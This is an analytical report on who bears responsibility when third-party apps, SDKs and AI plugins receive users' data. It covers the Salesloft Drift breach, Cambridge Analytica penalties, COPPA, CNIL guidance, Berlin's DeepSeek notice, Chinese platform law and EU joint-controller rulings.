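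In October 2025, a hacking group threatened to publish data it claimed to have stolen from Salesforce's clients. Bloomberg Law's *Salesforce Tells Clients It Won’t Pay Hackers for Extortion* (2025) linked the threat to Drift. Salesforce's refusal to pay is reasonable, because payment encourages further thefts and can't guarantee that the thieves delete their copies. But if the group publishes the data, the harm falls mainly on the clients and the people in their records.

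### Should the client who approved the connection answer?

Cloudflare accepted responsibility, writing that when attackers compromise the tools it selects, "we own the consequences". There is a good argument that other clients are responsible too, because each chose Drift, approved its access and decided what data to store where Drift could reach it. The people in the records often dealt only with the client. The GDPR also requires a controller to choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees of security.

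But a client had little chance of discovering that Salesloft was insecure. It could read audit reports and ask questions, but not search Salesloft's GitHub account for an intruder whom Salesloft itself had apparently missed. In September 2025, CyberScoop reported that Salesloft still had not explained how the intruder got into that account. The intruder also took data from Cloudflare and Tenable, which both sell security products. It would be unreasonable to expect a property-software company to investigate Salesloft more thoroughly than those two did, and wasteful for 700 clients to inspect the same developer separately.

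This excuses a client for not predicting the theft, but not for how much data Drift could reach. A website chat agent has no obvious need for Social Security numbers. If AppFolio could have approved narrower access, it bears much of the responsibility for exposing them. If it could only use Drift by granting broad access, Salesloft and Salesforce bear more of the responsibility. Cloudflare advised other companies to give each plugin only the access it needs, which suggests that clients usually had some choice.

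The case against a client is stronger when the client had received a specific warning. *Salesforce Data Breach Was 'Highly Preventable', Louis Vuitton Lawsuit Claims* (Martin, 2026) describes a suit alleging that Louis Vuitton ignored Salesforce's advice about criminals who trick employees over the phone. A company can train its employees to resist such calls, but training at Cloudflare would not have protected a token in Salesloft's systems.

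Salesforce's defence that nobody broke into its platform also doesn't fully settle whether it shares responsibility. It was better placed than any single client to notice that Drift's tokens were being used from unfamiliar addresses to export data from many clients over ten days. The pattern may have been hard to spot at first, because exports are normal for business software. But Salesforce could limit how much a plugin exports before someone at the client confirms it, which would protect every client at once.

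Someone who connects an AI plugin to her personal email has even less control than these clients had. She approves the access, but she probably can't restrict which IP addresses can use the token, and she has no security team to search the logs after a theft. If the token is stolen from the developer, she depends on the developer or her email provider to notice and tell her, and the friends who wrote to her depend on her to tell them.

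## Facebook's app platform and Cambridge Analytica

In the best-known case of an app misusing personal data, a personality quiz on Facebook collected data about the people who took it and their Facebook friends, who made up most of those affected. The quiz's developer sold data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook's own interface supplied the data, so nobody had to steal an access token. Facebook prohibited developers from selling user data, but the case shows that such a rule can fail when the platform does little to check on them.

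### How the quiz reached people who never took it

Facebook, now called Meta, opened its platform to outside apps in 2007. Torys' *Federal Court of Appeal finds that Facebook breached obligations* (2024) explains that early versions of the platform let users give an app their friends' data as well as their own. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, built a quiz called "thisisyourdigitallife" and ran it commercially through his company, Global Science Research (GSR).

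People who took the quiz signed in with Facebook and approved a list of permissions. This let the app read parts of their profiles, such as their birthdays, locations and the pages they had liked. The app could also read similar details about their friends, unless those friends had changed a setting that controlled what other people's apps could see. Facebook didn't notify the friends, and many of them probably didn't know the setting existed. A small number of users also let the app read their messages, including what other people had written to them.

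About 270,000 people installed the quiz app. Facebook later estimated that the app had collected data about as many as 87 million people, or roughly 320 for each person who installed it. Cambridge Analytica said it had received data on no more than 30 million people, but even 30 million would be more than 100 for each person who installed the app.

GSR used the data to predict people's personalities, and Cambridge Analytica's parent company, SCL, matched the results to US voter records for political advertising. According to Canada's Federal Court of Appeal, these events took place between November 2013 and December 2015.

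### A rule without checks

Facebook's policy required developers to request only the data their app needed and to use friends' data only within the app, for the benefit of the person who had installed it. It prohibited them from selling user data or passing it to data brokers and advertising services. As written, these limits were about as strict as the ones OpenAI now sets for plugins.

Developers accepted Facebook's policy by clicking "I agree" when they registered an app. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Facebook did no other screening before it gave them access. Canada's privacy commissioner found that Facebook checked whether the link to an app's privacy policy worked, but not the policy's contents. The terms Kogan showed users allowed GSR to sell their data, which Facebook's rules prohibited. Facebook's chief technology officer told a UK parliamentary committee in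 2018 that the company hadn't read all of those terms.

Facebook also missed a warning from its own reviewers. In 2014, it began reviewing apps that requested more than basic data through a new version of its interface. GSR applied that May, and Facebook refused because the quiz didn't need the requested data. But the refusal applied only to the new version, so the quiz could keep collecting friends' data through the old one for another year.

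Facebook removed the app in 2015, after journalists reported the sale, and asked Cambridge Analytica to delete the data. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica certified that they had deleted it. In 2018, journalists reported that Cambridge Analytica still had the data, and Facebook suspended the company and Kogan, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Facebook did not adequately protect user data in Cambridge Analytica scandal*. Facebook did not start telling the people affected until then, more than two years after it had learned of the sale.

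The policy gave Facebook a clear reason to remove the app and demand that the data be deleted, but it didn't prevent the sale. Facebook learned from the press about the sale and the failure to delete the data.

### Who paid, and for what

| Year | Who | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Facebook | Deceptive practices under the US FTC Act | An order lasting 20 years, but no fine |
| 2018 | Facebook | Fairness and security duties in the UK's Data Protection Act 1998 | £500,000 fine |
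| 2019 | Facebook | Breach of the 2012 order | $5 billion penalty and a stricter order |
| 2019 | Facebook | Misleading investors, under US securities law | $100 million |
| 2019 | Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and its former chief executive | Deceptive practices under the FTC Act | Orders to delete the data and not mislead people, but no fine |
| 2019 | SCL Elections, part of the same group as Cambridge Analytica | Ignoring a UK regulator's notice | £15,000 fine |
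| 2022 | Meta | US users' privacy, contract and negligence claims | $725 million settlement |
| 2025 | Meta's directors and officers | Shareholders' claims that they had failed in their duties | $190 million settlement |
| 2026 | Meta | Claims by 46 US states and two territories | $459.3 million settlement |
| 2026 | Meta | New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act | $25 billion penalty, which Meta plans to appeal |

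In 2011, before Kogan built his quiz, the FTC accused Facebook of misleading users in several ways, including about how much of their data apps received. Facebook had also told users that it checked the security of apps with a "Verified Apps" badge, but the FTC alleged that it had checked them no more than any others. The 2012 order settling these charges prohibited Facebook from misrepresenting how it shared data with outsiders and required a privacy programme with regular independent assessments.

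The 2012 settlement order cost Facebook nothing at first because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. The FTC can seek a penalty once a company has broken an order, which made the later $5 billion penalty possible. Facebook promised users control over their information through its privacy settings, but the FTC alleged in 2019 that users who limited a post to friends were still sharing it with the apps those friends used. Facebook had briefly warned users about this on its main settings page, but removed the warning a few months after the order took effect.

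The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) resolved the alleged violations of the earlier order. The penalty equalled about a month of Facebook's 2018 revenue, but it covered Facebook's handling of friends' data and apps in general, not just Kogan's sale.

The ICO, the UK regulator, fined Facebook £500,000, equal to about six minutes of that revenue. This was the most the 1998 Act allowed, and Bird & Bird quote the commissioner's view that a higher penalty would otherwise have been "reasonable and proportionate". Facebook appealed, then agreed to pay without admitting liability, according to ITPro's *Facebook agrees to pay £500,000 ICO fine*.

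The developer and the buyer paid far less than the platform. The FTC alleged that they had deceived people who took the quiz by saying it wouldn't collect their names or other identifying information. Kogan and Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive, settled. Cambridge Analytica, which had gone out of business in 2018, didn't contest the case. SCL was fined £15,000 for disobeying an ICO order to give an American voter the data it held about him.

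The later settlements concern Facebook's conduct more broadly. In *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*, Kint (2026) reports that the states released Meta from claims related to Cambridge Analytica, including future claims based on facts that nobody yet knows. The $190 million goes to Meta itself, because the shareholders sued on the company's behalf. Of the payments in the table, only the $725 million was for Facebook users, who received an average of about $30. They could claim whether or not Kogan's app had collected their data.

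New Mexico didn't join the states' settlement. Meta argued that the $725 million settlement also protected it from New Mexico's claims, but the state disagreed (Fortune, 2023). The state took its case to trial, and in September 2026 a jury found that Meta had wilfully misled the public in 26 statements. Some of these statements were about hate speech and misinformation, so the $25 billion isn't only for sharing data with apps.

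The size of the penalty comes mostly from how the jury counted violations. The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026) explains that the total of almost 44 million violations reflects the statements and their expected audiences, not the number of people affected. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, Meta would have owed about $219.5 billion, which the judge reduced to $25 billion. According to Stan's *Meta to pay $25B in New Mexico case over misleading Facebook users* (2026), Meta's lawyers object that the jury never found that anyone in New Mexico had seen the statements or been harmed by them. An appeals court could still greatly reduce the $25 billion penalty.

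### What the 2019 order requires

Facebook must now obtain a yearly certification from developers who receive users' non-public data, in which they confirm that they follow its terms and state why they need each type of data. It must remove developers who don't certify or can't justify their need for specific data, according to Help Net Security's *FTC wants Facebook to boost accountability and transparency, imposes $5 billion penalty*.

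The order also requires Facebook to monitor developers through manual reviews, automated scans and at least yearly testing or audits. Facebook must base any penalty for a developer on factors such as how serious the violation was. The FTC had alleged that Facebook sometimes enforced its rules less strictly against developers who were valuable to its business.

If a developer misuses the data of 500 or more users, Facebook must document the incident and report it to the FTC and an independent assessor within 30 days of discovering it. The quiz users' friends wouldn't have learned of the misuse through this rule alone, because the report doesn't go to them.

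According to JD Supra, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, must also personally certify that the company complies. Two of the FTC's five commissioners still voted against the settlement. They considered it too lenient, partly because it protected Facebook's executives from some claims and left the company's business model intact.

The yearly certifications are useful mainly against careless developers. A company that has forgotten why it collects birthdays may stop when it has to give a reason. But a dishonest developer can sign a false certification, as Kogan and Cambridge Analytica did when they certified that they had deleted the data, so the testing requirement is probably more important.

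### Was Facebook the victim?

Facebook's defence in 2018 was that it was not to blame because Kogan had deceived it, promising not to sell the data and then selling it. The people who took the quiz had agreed to share their data, their friends could have changed their settings, and the sale took place outside Facebook's systems. Well before it learned of the sale, Facebook had also announced that it would close the interface that gave apps access to friends' data, and it removed the app soon after the first press report.

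Meta's lawyers made a related argument in New Mexico, saying that the state had five years to gather evidence and found only one other data breach (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion*, 2026). If so, Kogan may have been unusual. But a platform that rarely checks its developers will rarely catch misuse, so a low number of known cases is weak evidence that few existed.

Regulators mainly held that Facebook was at fault before Kogan sold anything, because it had given an app the data of people who had never used the app. The ICO found that this was unfair and that Facebook also "failed to make suitable checks on apps and developers", according to PogoWasRight's *ICO issues maximum £500,000 fine to Facebook*, a repost of the regulator's statement. Research Live's *Facebook fined by ICO over Cambridge Analytica scandal* reports that Elizabeth Denham, then the UK's information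 commissioner, said Facebook had failed to protect users "before, during and after" the misuse.

Canadian judges have disagreed about Facebook's responsibility for user data shared with apps. In 2023, the Federal Court dismissed the privacy commissioner's case. It found too little evidence that Facebook had failed to obtain meaningful consent, and it accepted that Facebook's duty to safeguard data ended once an app received the data. In 2024, the Federal Court of Appeal reversed the decision, concluding that Facebook had invited millions of apps onto its platform without adequately supervising them, according to Canadian Press' *Supreme Court of Canada to hear Facebook privacy case* (2025).

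The Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the case. One issue, according to Mondaq's *Privacy Goes to the Top Court*, is how closely a company must monitor the third parties it discloses data to. The hearing was due in March 2026, and no ruling appears to have been reported by early December. If Meta wins on that issue, a platform in Canada might have few duties after it discloses data, which is close to what OpenAI's terms already provide.

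Facebook's defence is strongest for the sale of the data. Kogan chose to sell it, and a developer determined to hide a sale could have written harmless-looking terms and passed an ordinary review. The defence is much weaker for how he got the friends' data, because Facebook built the interface, allowed the sharing by default and left the quiz connected after refusing Kogan's request for more data. Quiz takers could agree to share their own data, but it is hard to see how each could agree on behalf of 320 friends.

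### Policing developers or restricting the interface

Facebook tried to remedy the problem by restricting the data apps could get through its interface and later by investigating the developers who had already received data.

The investigation began in 2018, when Zuckerberg promised to examine apps that had been given access to large amounts of data. Facebook suspended tens of thousands of them. Kint describes an internal report, which Meta had fought to keep sealed, showing that tens of thousands of developers associated with countries such as China, Russia and Iran had access to user data. Access doesn't prove misuse, but Facebook had little way to find out what so many developers had done with copies of the data on their own servers.

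Facebook had also promised to tell users when apps misused their data. The judge in New Mexico found that it notified users about only two apps out of thousands (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). Apps tied to misuse had reached the data of at least 1.1 million people in the state. The jury also found that the company made misleading statements about the investigation, as Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports.

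Restricting the interface did much more to limit future harm. In April 2014, Facebook announced that new apps could no longer collect data about a user's friends unless those friends used the app too. Existing apps had another year to adapt. Under the new rules, Kogan's quiz could have collected data on only the 270,000 people who installed it, or about 0.3% of the 87 million. The limit would have held regardless of what Kogan told Facebook, because the interface would no longer have supplied the friends' data.

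Because of the change, some honest apps lost features that depended on friends' data. The year's delay also let the quiz keep collecting data, and the FTC alleges that certain developers kept access until at least June 2018. Technical limits can also fail. Facebook announced in 2018 that apps would lose access to a user's data if the user hadn't opened them for 90 days, but in 2020 it disclosed that about 5,000 developers had continued to receive some data after the cutoff.

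The change also could not recover data that developers had already copied. Facebook still needed investigations, audits and legal threats for that, so policing had a purpose even though it worked badly. Facebook could have done more good by restricting the interface before developers copied the data.

AI platforms can only partly copy this remedy. Facebook could cut off friends' data fairly cleanly because apps requested it through separate, named permissions. A plugin's free-text field has no "friends' data" permission to remove.

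## What regulators have asked of mobile app stores and embedded code

A directory of AI plugins resembles a mobile app store, where developers submit software, the store's operator checks it, and users choose what to install. Once installed, a plugin behaves more like embedded code, which is another company's software inside an app. The user opens one product, and some of their data goes to a company they may never have heard of. Regulators have asked much more of companies that embed such code than of app stores, so it matters which comparison fits an AI platform better.

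Embedded code usually comes as a software development kit (SDK), which app makers use to add payments, notifications or advertising without writing everything themselves. An SDK has all the permissions that the user gave the app containing it. If she lets a weather app see her location, an advertising SDK inside the app can see it too. Gori Savellini, Squartini and Riccaboni (2026), in *A large-scale dataset of Android applications and their SDK dependencies*, searched the code of 99,722 Android apps and found 246 tracking SDKs from 197 providers. They did not run the code, so their data can't show how many apps sent anything.

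### Children's apps in the United States

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services aimed at children under 13 to notify parents and get their consent before collecting a child's personal data. The FTC enforces the act through a rule. When it revised the rule in 2013, it had to decide who owes these duties if a children's app contains another company's code. The FTC calls such code a "plug-in", meaning things like advertising software and social media buttons, not AI plugins.

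Under the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2013), an app's publisher is strictly liable for what the embedded code collects. The publisher must notify parents and get their consent even if it never sees the data. This reversed the FTC's earlier policy, which put the whole duty on the company collecting the data. The FTC reasoned that the publisher chooses the code, benefits from the features or advertising revenue, and is best placed to reach parents. Otherwise, it said, companies could collect children's data "with no one responsible for such collection".

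Publishers objected that small app makers often have no close relationship with the advertising networks they use, and that the cost would discourage these makers from producing apps for children. Disney proposed letting a publisher rely on what the code's provider told it, as long as the publisher had made reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised collection. The FTC refused this exemption because it didn't think parents should have to work out which companies were collecting data through an app. It promised only to consider a publisher's diligence when deciding whether to bring a case.

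The provider of the embedded code is liable only if it actually knows that it is collecting data through a children's service. The FTC expects a provider to learn this mostly when the publisher tells it or when someone who works there recognises that the service is for children. The FTC had first proposed that a provider would also be liable if it had reason to know. Providers complained that this would force them to investigate their customers, which some privacy groups wanted. The weakness of the test the FTC chose is that a provider is less likely to become liable if it never asks about its customers.

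The FTC's COPPA rule exempts app stores unless they collect personal data from children themselves. Apple argued for this exemption in five meetings with FTC officials in the autumn of 2012, according to MacRumors' *FTC Expands COPPA to Cover Apps, Exempts 'Platforms' Like App Store* (2012). The FTC explained that it had never meant to cover stores that "merely offer the public access to someone else's child-directed content".

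ChatGPT decides when to call a plugin, writes the text the plugin receives and shows the result in its own chat. That makes OpenAI look more like a publisher that lets another company collect data from its users than a store that only offers access to plugins. ChatGPT isn't aimed at children under 13, but the FTC applies the same strict standard to a general service that lets embedded code collect data from a user it actually knows to be a child. OpenAI could reply that the FTC's 2013 rule covers data another company collects "directly from users", whereas a plugin gets its text from ChatGPT's model. The rule predates AI plugins and doesn't settle the point.

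The FTC also treats a service as collecting any personal information that a child enters in an optional text box. For public posts, the service is not considered to be collecting this information if it takes reasonable measures to delete virtually all of it before the post appears, and from its own records. The FTC previously required the service to delete all of it, which discouraged companies from using automated filters.

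COPPA doesn't protect the pregnant sister in the birthday dinner example, but the same approach would suit a booking plugin's special-requests box. The booking company would be responsible for a note about the pregnancy even though it only asked about the table. It could reduce that responsibility by filtering out health details as they arrive.

#### Robot toys and a hidden location tracker

Apitor, a Chinese company, sells robot toys for children aged 6 to 14, who program them with a free app. The US government brought a complaint against Apitor on 2 September 2025, according to Perkins Coie's *Minor Coordinates, Major Concerns*. The FTC said Android users had to turn on location sharing to use the app. The app contained an SDK called JPush, which collected children's precise locations and allowed JPush's developer to use them for any purpose, including advertising. Apitor didn't tell parents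 or ask for their consent.

Apitor claimed in its privacy policy that it complied with COPPA, but JPush's policy mentioned location tracking. The FTC now advises companies to read their SDK vendors' policies. Apitor might have found the problem by reading JPush's, so strict liability seems less harsh here than it would if JPush had hidden the tracking.

The case was against Apitor, not JPush's developer. Apitor agreed to make sure any third-party software it uses complies with COPPA, and to delete the data it had collected unless parents consented. It also agreed to a $500,000 penalty, but the FTC suspended the penalty because Apitor couldn't pay. Apitor will owe the money only if it lied about its finances. The settlement doesn't directly require JPush's developer to delete its own copies of the children's locations.

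The FTC amended the COPPA rule again in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. It kept publishers' strict liability and the actual-knowledge test for providers. The main change for embedded code is that publishers now need separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. A parent can let a child use a drawing app without agreeing to share the child's data with an advertising company. The amendments left app stores outside the rule, although some states, including Utah, have passed laws that require stores to check users' ages.

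### France divides the duties among five parties

France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, published recommendations for mobile apps in September 2024 and amended them in 2025. The amended *Recommendation on mobile applications* distinguishes the publisher, which offers the app to users, from the developer, which writes the code. With AI plugins, one company often fills both roles.

| Party | Role under the GDPR | What the CNIL recommends |
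|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Controller | Map its partners, manage consent and limit the app's permissions |
| Developer | None if it only delivers code; processor if it handles data for the publisher | Advise the publisher, choose SDKs carefully and secure the app |
| SDK provider | Processor when it works only for the publisher; controller when it uses data for itself | Document the SDK properly and help manage consent |
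| Operating system provider | Often none for data inside other companies' apps; controller for its own uses | Provide tools for consent and keep the system secure |
| Store | None for setting review rules; controller for its own uses | Check apps against basic data-protection rules and let users report problems |

The CNIL assigns these roles separately for each operation. Suppose an SDK reads an identifier from a user's phone, and its provider uses the identifier to compile statistics and improve its own service. The publisher and the provider are jointly responsible for collecting the identifier, because the publisher allowed it, but the provider alone is responsible for the statistics. By the same reasoning, OpenAI and the booking company could share responsibility for sending the special request, but not for the pram advertisements.

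The CNIL finds that an app store doesn't process users' personal data merely by setting rules for apps and reviewing them, so these activities don't make it liable under the GDPR. The CNIL cites a 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that imposing contract terms on another company isn't enough to create joint control. OpenAI and Anthropic could use this argument for their directories. It seems right about review, because a platform that became liable for every plugin it checked would have a reason to check less.

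But the argument doesn't cover what happens after installation. An ordinary phone app sends a diner's details to the booking company without involving the store, whereas ChatGPT and Claude send the details themselves. The CNIL invites companies in similar software environments, such as smart speakers and car dashboards, to borrow any of its advice that applies to them. A company running an AI platform that did so would need to read the advice for publishers as well as for stores.

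The CNIL's past penalties fit this division of roles. In December 2022 it fined Apple €8 million over personalised advertising in the App Store. The fine concerned Apple's own use of data, not another company's app. The CNIL also fined Voodoo, a games publisher, €3 million for using an identifier for advertising without consent.

The CNIL planned to start inspecting mobile apps in spring 2025 (Werner, 2024, *CNIL issues mobile app privacy guide, plans enforcement*). In January 2025 it added that it would pay particular attention to SDK providers. No penalty from these inspections appears to have been reported by early December 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how the CNIL's recommendations work in practice.

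### Berlin reports DeepSeek to Apple and Google

Sometimes a regulator can't enforce the law against the company that has the data. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI chatbot, stores its users' messages, uploaded files and location information in China, and the company has no office in the European Union. Under the GDPR, data sent out of the EU must keep a comparable level of protection. In May 2025, Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to meet this requirement, stop the transfers or withdraw its app from German stores, but DeepSeek did none of these.

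On 27 June 2025, Kamp, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). She decided against a fine because she couldn't enforce it in China, according to Matussek's *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal*.

Article 16 lets anyone notify a hosting service of content they consider illegal. The service must consider the notice promptly and objectively, but it can disagree. A hosting service normally isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it can lose this protection if it learns of the content and fails to act. A notice counts as giving it that knowledge only if a careful service could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Apple can recognise a pirated film fairly easily,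 but it is much harder to assess whether Chinese law protects Germans' data well enough.

Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back* reported that by August, Google had declined to remove the app and Apple hadn't answered. Apple later refused too. Kamp, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, said in her annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, that she planned to file a complaint through the stores' own complaint systems. If that failed, she could take the dispute to an independent settlement body, which can't impose a binding decision on the stores. No result of the complaint appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

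Theodore Christakis, a law professor, thinks Kamp chose the wrong legal tool. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises his argument that her approach makes Apple and Google judge complicated privacy disputes, and that a non-binding notice could make an app "illegal" in one country but not another. For companies that have no EU office and refuse to cooperate, he would use a formal order under Article 9 of the same act, which the recipient could challenge in court.

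Christakis also doubts that DeepSeek broke the GDPR rule Kamp cited. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a user who sends data directly to a company outside the EU isn't making a "transfer". But Kamp also objected to DeepSeek passing the data to other companies in China that process it on its behalf, and that step might count as a transfer. Apple and Google would have to resolve this dispute before they could say whether the app was illegal, which supports Christakis's more general point.

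Apple and Google don't carry the messages that DeepSeek's users type, but OpenAI would send user data to a Chinese plugin in ChatGPT. If a European user asked that plugin to book a hotel, a regulator could investigate OpenAI's own disclosure under the GDPR and order it to stop, without having to persuade OpenAI that the plugin was illegal content. OpenAI might respond that the user instructed it to send the data, but the regulator would still have an ordinary GDPR case against a company with an office in Ireland.

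### China requires large platforms to act

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, gives large platforms duties over the companies that use them. Under Article 58, a platform with a huge number of users and a complex business must set rules for how those companies handle personal data and stop serving any that seriously violate the law in doing so. It must also set up an independent supervisory body, made up mainly of outsiders, and regularly report to the public on how it protects personal data.

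The duty to stop serving violators is the clearest difference from the German case, where Apple and Google could reject Kamp's notice and keep DeepSeek in their stores. A platform covered by Article 58 can't lawfully keep an app after concluding that its developer has seriously broken the law. But the article doesn't define "serious", so the platform must decide what qualifies.

The Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, define a large platform as one with at least 50 million registered users or 10 million monthly active users, a complex business, and a major effect on matters such as national security or the economy. App stores of any size must check apps for data security. If an app breaks the law or a mandatory standard, the store must respond, for example by issuing a warning, refusing to list the app or removing it. When a company on a platform harms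 users by breaking the rules, both the company and the platform can be held legally responsible.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, proposed further rules for large platforms in November 2025. In January 2026, it proposed rules on app data collection that would also cover SDKs and app stores. Both proposals continue the policy of giving each company in the chain its own duties. This policy is similar to the CNIL's approach but is backed by stronger powers.

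The Chinese authorities had used stores to control apps even before Article 58. In July 2021, they ordered stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi for illegally collecting personal data. People who already had the app could keep using it, so the removal mainly stopped Didi from gaining new customers. The case shows that a government can act quickly through a store. Some people would object to this power because a state can also use it against apps it dislikes for reasons other than privacy, and users may have no way to tell which reason was behind a removal.

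### From a policy link to a privacy label

OpenAI and Anthropic both require plugin developers to link to a privacy policy. Mobile stores adopted this practice after six companies, including Apple, Google and Amazon, reached an agreement with California's attorney general, Kamala Harris, in February 2012. California already required commercial online services to post a policy if they collected Californians' personal data, but many apps had none. The companies agreed to give developers a place to submit a policy or a link to one, and to let users report apps that didn't comply.

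The agreement made privacy policies easier to find but didn't require the stores to check whether they were true. California still held the app's publisher responsible. In December 2012, it sued Delta Air Lines for offering an app without a privacy policy, but the courts dismissed the case because a federal law on airlines overrode the state's claim. The borrowed and empty policies in the GPT Store show that requiring a link to a policy achieves little when nobody reads the policy.

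App stores later added privacy labels, which summarise an app's data practices on its store page. Apple introduced them in December 2020 and Google in 2022. A label takes seconds to read, but the developer fills it in, as with the privacy policy.

Koch, Wessels and colleagues tested Apple's privacy labels in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022). They put invented personal data on iPhones, opened 1,687 apps from the German App Store, and recorded what the apps sent before anyone tapped anything. At least 276 apps, or about 16%, sent data that their labels didn't declare. The true share was probably higher, because many apps send more data once a user signs in or starts using them. Labels were still new, so developers may have improved since, but the study shows that Apple had approved apps without making sure their labels were accurate.

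More recently, *Many a Little Makes a Mickle* (Liao and Xing, 2026) examined the code, rather than the labels, of 9,875 Android app packages, all from apps with at least 10 million downloads. In 76.44% of them, it found at least one warning sign of excessive data use, such as requesting sensitive permissions that the code never used. A warning sign doesn't prove that an app broke the law, and some have good explanations. For instance, a navigation app has to send a location over the internet. But the result suggests that popularity and a place in a major store are weak evidence that an app collects only what it needs.

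Liao and Xing also asked AI models to write Android code for 30 tasks. The models often produced the same risky practices as human developers, but these disappeared when the instructions included the researchers' privacy guidelines. The researchers judged the code by the same guidelines, so this was a fairly easy test. Still, AI platforms could easily offer similar guidelines to plugin developers, many of whom presumably write code with the platforms' models.

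#### Apple's rule on third-party AI

In November 2025, Apple changed its App Review Guidelines to mention AI. An app must clearly disclose where it will share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and get the user's explicit permission first. If a restaurant's iPhone app sends diners' messages to an outside AI model to write replies, the restaurant must now tell diners and get their permission, and a sentence deep in its privacy policy isn't enough.

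Apple wrote the new wording for data that apps send to AI companies, but with plugins, an AI company's app sends data to other companies. The older part of the rule covers this too, because it applies to third parties in general. When someone uses the ChatGPT app on an iPhone to book a table, OpenAI shares her data with the booking company, so Apple could require OpenAI to get her explicit permission. OpenAI would probably argue that she gave it on the screen where she connected the plugin. Apple's rule doesn't clearly require anything more, such as showing her the exact text of each message before sending it.

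Apple's reviewers, like OpenAI's, can't see everything a developer's server later sends to another company. Apple can remove an app that breaks the rule, but it doesn't promise to compensate the user.

### How much should a store decide?

The four approaches would lead to different outcomes in the Healthy Chef case, in which the builder of a custom GPT added an advertising service, Adzedek, that received users' full queries. None of these regulators has ruled on the case, so the table shows how each approach would apply.

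| Approach | The GPT's builder | Adzedek | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA, if the GPT was for children under 13 | Liable for what Adzedek collected | Liable only if it knew the GPT was for children | Not liable as a store, but perhaps liable if it knew a user was a child |
| The CNIL's recommendations | Responsible for letting Adzedek collect the query | Also responsible for collecting it, and solely responsible for its own later uses | No GDPR role from review, but probably one from sending the query |
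| A notice under the Digital Services Act | Could lose its listing and contest the decision | No new duty from a notice about the GPT | Must consider the notice but can reject it |
| China's Article 58, if the platform was large enough | Would lose access after a serious violation | Would also lose access after a serious violation | Must set rules and cut off serious violators |

Giving stores more responsibility helps when regulators can't collect a penalty from a developer. Apitor couldn't pay its penalty, and Berlin's regulator couldn't enforce one against DeepSeek. Apple and Google have money, offices in Europe and the United States, and control over what their stores offer. An AI platform is in much the same position as these stores when a plugin's developer is a two-person company or is on another continent.

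But a store's owner may also compete with the companies it judges. France's competition authority notes that Apple and Google each run an operating system and a store while supplying SDKs and publishing apps. Reuters' *Apple To Change App Data Consent Rules, German Regulator Says* (2026) reports that Germany's Federal Cartel Office found Apple's consent prompts favoured its own apps over other developers'. OpenAI could face a similar conflict if it offered its own restaurant bookings and decided how alarming the warnings for rival booking plugins should look.

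Regulators could reduce this conflict by making the platform apply the same rules to its own services and by letting developers appeal. They could also ask an AI platform to block a particular disclosure, such as a guest's pregnancy, instead of removing the plugin. A phone store mostly has to choose between keeping an app and removing it, because the app's data doesn't pass through the store.

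## European court rulings on shared responsibility, up to Russmedia

When a user's words pass through ChatGPT or Claude to a plugin, the platform and the plugin's developer both influence what data is sent. EU law can treat two such companies as joint controllers. Four judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, show when it does so, in cases about a Facebook page, a Like button, an advertising standard and an online marketplace.

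In each case, a national court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law and then had to decide the dispute itself. The first two judgments apply the directive that preceded the GDPR, but the definition of a controller is nearly the same in both laws.

### Wirtschaftsakademie: a company's page on Facebook

Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein, a German education company, promoted itself through a Facebook fan page. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about them, according to 5RB, a London barristers' chambers. IAB Europe (2018), an advertising trade association that later had its own case before the court, says neither the company nor Facebook had told visitors about the cookies. The regional data-protection authority ordered the company to deactivate the page. The company objected that it wasn't the controller of the data Facebook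 collected.

In 2018, the Court of Justice ruled that a company with a fan page on Facebook was jointly responsible with Facebook for processing visitors' data. By creating the page, the company had enabled Facebook to place cookies on visitors' devices. It could also set criteria for the visitor statistics, such as age or location, so it helped decide why and how Facebook processed the data. The company was jointly responsible even though it saw only anonymous totals. The court's press release, *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018), adds that the German regulator could act against either the company or Facebook's German subsidiary.

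The court limited joint responsibility by holding that merely using Facebook doesn't make someone a controller and that joint controllers need not be equally responsible. The company couldn't change Facebook's cookies, for example, but it could take down its page.

A booking company that publishes a plugin also uses another company's platform to reach customers. By analogy, it could share responsibility for something the platform does, for instance if it chose the criteria for statistics the platform compiled about diners.

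### Fashion ID: one button, several operations

Fashion ID, an online clothes shop, put Facebook's Like button on its website. When a page loaded, the visitor's browser sent Facebook her IP address and some technical details, whether or not she clicked the button or had a Facebook account. Neither company had informed visitors or asked for their consent, according to Arthur Cox's *The Perils of Plug-ins for Website Operators* (2019). A German consumer group sued the shop.

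The German court asked whether the shop could be a controller when it had no influence over what Facebook did with the data. In 2019, the Court of Justice divided the processing into separate operations. It ruled that the shop and Facebook jointly controlled the collection of the data and its transmission to Facebook, but that the shop wasn't a controller of what Facebook did afterwards.

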